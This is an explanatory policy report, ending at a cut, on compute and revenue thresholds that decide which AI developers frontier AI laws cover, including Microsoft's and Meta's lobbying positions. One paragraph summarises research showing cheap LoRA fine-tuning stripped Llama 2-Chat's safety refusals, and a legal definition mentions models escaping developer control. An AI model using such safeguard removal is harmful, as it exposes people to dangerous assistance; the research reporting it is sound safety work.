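# Coverage Thresholds in AI Companies' Regulatory Proposals and Whom They Would Bind

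## What a coverage threshold does and where existing laws set it

A coverage threshold is the test in a law, or in a proposal for one, that decides which developers or models must obey it. Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, need one because thousands of organisations train AI models, and most of those models do things like sort parcels, flag fraud or read scans. Applying rules about catastrophes to them would create paperwork for their makers without benefiting the public. So legislators try to single out a small group of developers. Since 2023 the US government, the European Union and three US states have each chosen a test, and AI developers, including Anthropic and Meta, have proposed their own or opposed those on offer. These developers have an interest in the outcome, because the test they ask for would determine whether the law binds them, their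 rivals and much smaller firms.

### What covered developers must do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains most of the duties that recur elsewhere. These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers such harm only if it results from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model escaping the control of its developer or user.

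SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that sets out how they test their models for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, and how they guard unreleased models against theft. They must assess each new model under that framework and publish a summary of the results by the time the model is released. Every developer of a frontier model, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. From 2028, large developers must also hire an outside auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

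These are mostly duties to disclose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, defends that choice by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law, SB 53, as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can use. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages those risks.

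Congress is discussing heavier duties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and that a House discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. The threshold matters more as the duties grow, because a company could lose a good deal by having to wait for permission to release its product, but loses little by having to publish a safety framework it already writes.

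### What a threshold can measure

Most frontier AI laws start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It is a total and not a speed, although the similar abbreviation FLOPS often stands for operations per second. The totals are hard to picture. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. The two figures that dominate the debate, 10^25 and 10^26, look like neighbours but differ by a factor of ten. (What goes into the count is a dispute of its own.)

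A compute cutoff is a coverage threshold set at a fixed amount of training compute. It is a model-based rule because it depends on a property of the model, regardless of who made it. An entity-based rule depends on the company's size or activity, such as its yearly revenue or research spending. A developer can estimate before a training run whether a model will cross a compute cutoff, and a model that crosses it stays above it. Revenue changes every year, so an entity-based rule can start or stop covering a company that has not changed its models.

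Open-weight models complicate both kinds of rule. These are models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whether or not the licence meets a formal definition of open source. People other than the original developer go on modifying them. SB 315 has no separate category for open-weight models in its definitions, and making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it. The act adds together the compute of the original training run and of any later fine-tuning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is not clear from that wording whether a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's 10^26 model has thereby become a frontier developer. (The EU relaxes some duties for open-source models, though not for those it classes as posing systemic risk.)

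### Two ways to get the line wrong

Compute and revenue are measures that officials can check, and coverage thresholds use them as proxies for danger. These proxies can fail by covering developers whose models are harmless or by missing developers whose models are dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that too broad a definition burdens relatively benign models, while too narrow a definition lets risky ones escape.

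Danger doesn't rise quite in step with compute, so a single compute threshold can cover models that pose little danger and also miss some that pose more. Critics raised this problem with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) survey of state bills records their worry that a threshold nobody could update would come to capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Raising the threshold would exempt more routine development but miss more of those smaller models, and lowering it would do the opposite.

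As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross any fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations when Illinois's law was new, and that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those models would not all be harmless, since a capable model does not become safe when many others catch up with it. Meanwhile, better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so some capable models fall below the threshold. The clearest example is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. New York's legislature at first included distilled models in its definition of a frontier model, but the March 2026 amendments removed them.

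Covering a harmless firm is also easier to notice than missing a dangerous one, because the harmless firm will complain about having to file reports. A dangerous developer below the threshold files nothing, and if the law is meant to gather evidence, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say of SB 53, the regulator loses the information that would reveal the gap. This seems a reason to give someone the power to adjust coverage, and lawmakers have tried several approaches. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as systemically risky based on its capabilities. California's law provides for periodic review of its definitions but leaves any changes to the legislature.

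### Joining two tests by "and" or by "or"

Many thresholds combine tests, and whether "and" or "or" joins them can matter as much as the figures. Suppose a small laboratory, Larch, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It spends $80 million of investors' money on the computing and has annual revenue of $40 million.

The New York State Senate's 2025 version of the RAISE bill defined a frontier model, distilled models aside, as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a compute cost above $100 million. Larch's model meets the first condition but not the second, so the definition excludes it. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, which would shield developers from some liability if they publish safety protocols, uses the same two figures but requires a model to exceed only one of them, so Larch's model would count as a frontier model.

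Two tests joined by "and" cover only the models that pass both, while the same tests joined by "or" also cover models that pass just one. The "and" rule can therefore never cover more models than the "or" rule, and it covers fewer whenever a firm is in Larch's position. A proposal with two tests is not necessarily stricter than a proposal with one, because a second test joined by "and" exempts firms that pass only the first.

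Whether "and" or "or" is better depends on which error one considers worse. An "and" rule exempts a company that crosses only one line by accident, such as a retailer with billions in revenue and one modest model, but it may also exempt a well-funded laboratory with few customers. An "or" rule covers the laboratory at the risk of covering the retailer too. Summaries can blur the distinction because, in ordinary English, "and" can describe an "or" rule. For example, "the law applies to models above 10^26 operations and to companies above $500 million in revenue" means that meeting either test is enough.

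### The lines in existing law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first of these thresholds in US federal policy. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gave no compute figure. Crowell & Moring note that it leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

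The EU's AI Act sets the lowest general threshold of the group. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have the "high-impact capabilities" that place it in the class of models with systemic risk. The developer may argue that its model does not belong in that class. Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

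California's SB 53 has two tiers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is a developer of such a model that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers. The lower tier is a model-based rule with one test, and the upper tier adds an entity-based test that must also be met. New York adopted the same scheme when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as bringing the act into line with California's. They dropped the $100 million compute-cost test and the clause on distilled models. Illinois adopted the scheme in July. The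 Illinois revenue test includes a developer's affiliates, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the upper tier by training its models in a small subsidiary.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the $500 million threshold for large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a company would also need more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, whereas the state laws set no minimum revenue for that category.

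| Law or proposal | Training compute | Company revenue | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for mainly biological data | No test | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 (presumption of systemic risk) | No test | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for upper tier | In force since 1 January 2026 |
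| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for upper tier | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for upper tier | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million for any coverage; over $500 million for upper tier | Discussion draft; not law |

Larch's obligations would differ under almost every kind of rule here. If it offered its model in Europe, the presumption of systemic risk would apply. In the three states, it would be a lower-tier frontier developer, which must report incidents and publish a short transparency report but need not write a safety framework or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. The federal draft would not cover Larch because its revenue is $10 million below the threshold.

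On 23 July Obernolte introduced a successor to the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan among the cosponsors. It replaced the single revenue test with tests of both revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A large frontier developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending; a new class of very large developers would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation but not lower them. That restriction is odd because the official would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute cutoff. By December Trahan had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal sponsorship, and Congress had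 passed none of these bills.

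## Training-compute cutoffs and the numbers companies asked for

Developers calculate a model's training compute from its design or its chips' running time, because no instrument records it directly. They also have to decide which computations to count, so a compute cutoff is less exact than it looks. These decisions can determine whether the law applies to a model near the cutoff, but they hardly matter for one a hundred times above or below it. In 2025, Microsoft asked European officials to change both the EU's cutoff and the rules for counting compute towards it.

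### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text that the developer has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual estimate:

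training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also note that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so a single cutoff can replace separate limits on model size and data.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models, gives the same figure. This is almost four times the EU's cutoff, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. It is well under half of California's cutoff, so the model does not make Meta a frontier developer there.

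A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the chip-hours used by the chips' peak speed and by the share of that speed they reached in practice. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which peak at roughly 10^15 operations a second, and said they ran at around 40 per cent of that. The result is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16 per cent more than the first estimate. The difference doesn't affect whether Llama is covered, but under a 10^25 cutoff it would matter for a model that one method put at 0.95 × 10^25 and the other at 1.1 × 10^25.

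Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used to process any given token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, because the others do no computation for that token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's cutoff. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the cutoff.

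| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba, 2024) | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |

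Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters in total, but Moonshot would have needed more than three times the computation to reach the EU's cutoff. Moonshot and DeepSeek have since released newer models, so these figures don't show where Chinese open-weight models stand now. Even then, some Chinese models were above 10^25. Epoch AI puts Zhipu's GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10^25 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25.

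When a developer publishes neither a model's parameter count nor the number of training tokens, outsiders have to estimate its compute. Epoch AI grades the estimates in *AI Models*, its main database, by confidence. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of three of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of ten and a "speculative" one within a factor of thirty. The EU and California cutoffs are only a factor of ten apart. For some models, Epoch AI infers the compute from scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's cutoff for systemic-risk models, but the true figure was about half that.

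A regulator is in a better position because it can ask for the developer's records and may also be able to check them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that a company renting out the chips could potentially verify how much computing a customer used without seeing trade secrets.

### What goes into the count

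There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of text. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues recommended counting every computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's final guidelines use much the same test.

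The same model can fall under or over the EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations depending on which computation is counted. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 operations on a model's final pre-training run, 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning after pre-training, 2.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data, and 2 × 10^24 on an earlier run that it abandoned. Published estimates usually count only the final pre-training run, which gives 7 × 10^24. Adding reinforcement learning brings the total to 8.5 × 10^24, still under the cutoff. Adding synthetic data as well brings it to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over. Counting the abandoned run instead of the synthetic data would also put the model over, at 1.05 × 10^25.

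Failed runs are the easiest of these to deal with. If the developer throws away the parameters, a test based on parameter updates leaves the run out, because none of its updates carry over to the deployed model. This also seems right in principle, since the run does not make the released model more capable, though the engineers may well have learned something from it. A developer that restarts from a saved copy of the failed run should presumably count the compute used up to that copy.

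Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while learning from it takes about six. A developer that learns from only a small fraction of the attempts therefore uses most of its compute to produce them, and a count limited to the adjustments would miss that compute. Such methods have become more important since lawmakers chose their figures, and Erben and colleagues list them among the reasons why pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

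The same arithmetic applies to synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. If the two models are the same size and the developer keeps all the text, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. But if the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, compared with six for training. The compute total can then depend more on whether the discarded text counts than on whether synthetic data counts at all.

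The law must also decide how to count computing when one company modifies another's model. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a distinct model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. In the EU, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Hardly anyone who adapts that model will use that much, since it exceeds the EU's cutoff for systemic risk. For Kimi K2, a third is only 10^24 operations.

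A proportional rule thus lets companies that modify the largest models add the most compute before it covers them. This seems backwards if the largest models are the most dangerous, although the original developer keeps its duties either way. A fixed amount like SB 1047's sets the same limit for every company that modifies a model, but it would never have covered a developer that started from a small model and doubled its training compute.

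### Models and developers above each cutoff

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models from 12 developers. The American developers are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and the startup Inflection. The others are Mistral of France, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold.

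Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate, and two of those estimates exceed 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Some of the eight models without an estimate, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, may also exceed 10^26.

No publicly known model has reached 10^27. A later summary by Epoch AI, which links to data from July 2026, still lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The same summary says frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 10^27 about five months after Grok 4, so either some developer has passed 10^27 without disclosing it or the largest runs are no longer growing so fast. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a reason to expect some slowing: developers also need their chips to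 serve customers and run experiments, and training a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year.

### What Microsoft asked for

On 23 June 2025 Microsoft sent the German economy ministry a three-page paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public record of lobbying, lists Microsoft's German subsidiary as the author. The Commission had closed its public consultation on the guidelines a month earlier but did not present a revised version to the member states until 30 June, so the German government could still press for changes.

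Microsoft accepted training compute as an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. It preferred to test capabilities directly, but thought compute was better for now than the other proposed measures, because the amount of data is a poor guide to its quality and the amount invested is even less closely tied to capabilities. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group to which Microsoft belongs, had been more critical in May, calling the draft's approach "in essence, an arbitrary threshold" (BSA, 2025).

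Microsoft's largest request was to raise the systemic-risk cutoff from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August. It argued that the lower figure would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. Epoch AI estimated that 23 models fell between the two figures, including every listed model from Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and the three Chinese firms. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which Microsoft sold through its cloud service, were also among them. None of the 33 listed models was Microsoft's own, although Epoch AI had specifically reviewed the company's releases. The change would have removed the presumption of systemic risk from the 23 models, but the Commission could still have designated any of them individually.

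Microsoft was developing its own model. In August 2025 it announced MAI-1-preview, which it said it had trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would pass 10^25 operations in under three weeks but would need more than six months to pass 10^26. A run of two or three months would have ended between the old cutoff and the one Microsoft wanted.

Microsoft also asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. It said that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute used for the part they keep. The first point is fair, since discarded text can add a lot to the total. The second is less persuasive, because a developer could estimate the figure from the number of tokens it kept and the size of the model that generated them. Elsewhere in its paper, Microsoft asks officials to accept "robust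 estimation methods".

The change would have done little for Phi-4, Microsoft's best-known small model trained on synthetic data. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took some 8 × 10^23 operations. To bring the total to 10^25, Microsoft would have had to use more than ten times as many operations to generate data. The change would have helped most with models just below the cutoff, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which would cross it if Alibaba had to count 2.1 × 10^24 operations used to generate synthetic data.

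Finally, Microsoft opposed adding a base model's compute to that of a later modification. Under the draft guidelines, a modified model could enter the systemic-risk class if the combined total exceeded 10^25. A firm that used 2 × 10^23 to fine-tune a base model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 would become responsible for a systemic-risk model after doing 2 per cent of the computing. Microsoft objected that a company modifying someone else's model may not know the original figure, which developers would disclose to the authorities but not to their customers. It also warned that companies might avoid small safety improvements to stay below the cutoff.

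Microsoft seems right about that case. But if the two companies' computing is never added together, a developer could stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations and hand the model to a partner for another 9 × 10^24, and neither company would cross the cutoff. A test based on the modifier's share of the computing can distinguish these two cases. Microsoft's change would release firms that modify models close to 10^25. Microsoft itself was not one of them when it made MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which was far enough below the cutoff that Microsoft would have had to add nearly 7 × 10^24 operations to reach it.

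The final guidelines of 18 July kept synthetic data in the count. They raised one compute figure tenfold, but not the one Microsoft had singled out. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the draft had proposed about 10^22 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. The Commission raised this to 10^23, explaining that the smaller models among its examples came from academics and other non-commercial groups. It could make this change in guidelines because it had set the figure itself. The 10^25 cutoff is in the Act, and changing it takes a delegated act, a formal measure the Commission uses to amend details of a law.

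### Forecasts to 2028 and the EU's cutoff

How long a higher cutoff would stay selective depends on how quickly other developers reach it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated this by projecting the world's total AI compute and dividing it among models. They assumed the total would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided that share among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 per cent of all training compute.

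| Cutoff | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Raising the cutoff from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would have excluded more than nine in ten of the models above 10^25 in April 2025, but would exclude only about half by the end of 2028, on the median forecast. These figures are based on counts of models, not of covered developers. The counts could be too high because some of the models will never reach the European market, or too low because the database behind the forecast misses many less prominent models and the count excludes modified versions.

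Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached broadly similar results by projecting the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models each year. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030 the median is 235, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. If the median is right, by early 2027 Microsoft's preferred cutoff would cover as many models as the existing cutoff did when Microsoft complained about it.

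A cutoff that moves with the frontier would avoid this. Kumar and Manning found that a cutoff set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This is consistent with the advice of Erben and colleagues to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the rule would cover it, since a rival's larger run might release it. Models would also drop out of coverage as the largest run grew, without becoming any safer.

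The EU has kept its fixed figure. The AI Act's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the cutoff when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and does not limit the change to an increase. In August 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the cutoff among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to cross the cutoff in the coming months. No change appears to have followed, and the cutoff was still 10^25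 when the Commission gained full powers to enforce the rules in August 2026.

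## Meta's case against compute thresholds

Microsoft disputed the EU's figure but accepted training compute as the measure, which Meta had rejected a year earlier. In March 2024, Meta replied to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that Biden's executive order had told to report on open-weight models. In questions 8b and 8c, the NTIA asked whether a cutoff such as the order's 10^26 operations was useful for limiting risk in the long term, and whether a more robust measure existed. Meta answered both questions together, calling training compute "not a useful proxy for risk over time".

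Some of Meta's rivals had been more receptive to compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records that in May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best option then available.

Meta gave three reasons but no figures to support them. It claimed that compute does not correlate with a model's ability to cause significant harm beyond what existing technology allows. It added that smaller models, once fine-tuned, could cause the same harm with far less compute. Finally, it expected scaling laws and cheaper computing to let developers train models with much less compute than the order's cutoff.

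Instead of a compute cutoff, Meta wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop common evaluations and descriptions of threats. Officials could then use the results to set "standard thresholds", so Meta did not oppose all thresholds. It also wanted policy to focus on how people use models, and to divide responsibility among the developer, the companies that adapt or deploy a model, and the end user. For example, it thought a government agency that uses a model to provide social security benefits should meet a higher standard, whether the model is open or closed. Meta advised against "hard law at this time" but asked for eventual federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of rules.

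### Compute and added risk

Much of Meta's first claim depends on the words "beyond existing technology". Meta judged models by their marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. By this standard, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost nothing, however much compute went into it. Evidence that compute makes models more capable therefore doesn't refute Meta outright. But it makes a complete lack of correlation between compute and marginal risk hard to believe, because a model can add danger only if it can do something new.

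Strong evidence links training compute to capability. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a model's prediction errors fall as developers add parameters, data and compute. Meta cited them as a reason to expect cheaper training, but they are also the main reason to expect a model trained with more compute to be more capable. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores could not work if compute and scores were unrelated.

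The link from capability to danger is looser. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Opus 4 was one of the largest models of its day, which fits the idea that danger rises with compute. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, is a counterexample. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or about a fiftieth of the order's main cutoff. Its developers still thought the risk real enough to exclude viruses that infect humans from its training data.

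Regulators have set a separate, lower threshold for such models in Biden's order and in the US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that the Treasury prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if trained mainly on biological sequences. A regulator that sets two thresholds concedes that the same amount of compute can mean different risks in different models, but this is a much weaker point than Meta's.

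### Small models that match larger ones

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the Canadian AI developer Cohere, made the fullest version of Meta's second argument in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and gave many examples of small models that outperform larger ones. One was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that was less than a year older and had 22 times as many parameters.

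Parameter counts exaggerate the gap, though. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, and a compute cutoff counts that training. Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23, a roughly fivefold difference. The same applies to a comparison in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. The parameter count fell 142-fold, but the compute fell only about 34-fold. Microsoft also trained Phi-3-mini partly on text that other models generated.

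Even so, a 34-fold fall in two years is more than enough to take a model from above the US cutoff to below the European one. In December 2024, less than five months after releasing Llama 3.1 405B, Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, which scored higher than the larger model on a set of mathematics problems (77 per cent against 74) and lower on a harder version of MMLU (69 against 73). By the usual formula, the newer model took about a sixth of the compute, which puts it below the EU's cutoff, while the older model is above it. Meta credited the gain to better post-training methods.

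Distillation allows larger jumps in capability. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1. The resulting model solved 73 per cent of the problems in a demanding school mathematics competition, against 80 per cent for R1 and 9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would have taken less than a two-thousandth of the compute Alibaba used to train the original model. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on a model of the same size, without R1's examples, that model reached only 47 per cent.

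So the small model got much of its ability from a larger one. A cutoff that covers the larger model could still give a regulator some warning of what its smaller copies will do, but here the larger model, R1, was itself below 10^25.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing the model's trained refusals with a single graphics processor for less than $200. Afterwards, the model declined only about 1 per cent of harmful requests on one test. This supports Meta's claim that a little computing can change the risk a lot. The example is awkward for Meta, however, because the experiment relied on weights that Meta had published. If cheap modifications are the worry, the developer of the original model seems the natural one to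 regulate, because nobody can supervise everyone able to make them.

Critics of compute thresholds later gained an argument that Meta didn't make. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74 per cent of the same competition's problems with one attempt at each, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. Training compute was the same in both cases. The improvement came from extra compute spent running the model, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. Still, the user has to pay for that extra compute with every use, and both large and small models can benefit from it.

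### What falling costs do to a fixed cutoff

Meta's third claim mixes two trends that have opposite effects on how many models a fixed cutoff covers. Meta mentioned cheaper computing, which brings more models above the cutoff, but the effect it described, training with far less compute, comes from better methods, which let models stay below it.

The number of models above the cutoff has been growing so far, and Kumar and Manning expect it to keep growing through 2028. Meta was right, however, that the same figure would come to represent a different level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate has continued, a level of performance that required 10^26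 operations in March 2024 would require about 6 × 10^24 in December 2026. The figure would be 2 × 10^25 at the slow end of the range and 10^24 at the fast end.

The rate may be lower for small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained models with and without the main innovations of those years. They found that most of the measured gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models had been much slower than earlier estimates implied. This weakens the argument that models from modest training runs will soon match any model trained above the compute threshold, although distillation gives small developers another way to catch up.

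This claim is also in tension with Meta's first. If the concern is the danger a model adds to existing technology, then a model that matches the best of two years ago with far less compute adds little, because people already have those older models. In that case, a fixed cutoff becomes too strict over time, and legislators should raise it. If the concern is how much harm a model could do, whatever else is available, the cutoff becomes too lenient and they should lower it. Either way, the argument supports updating the cutoff, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Meta drew.

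### Compute as a first filter

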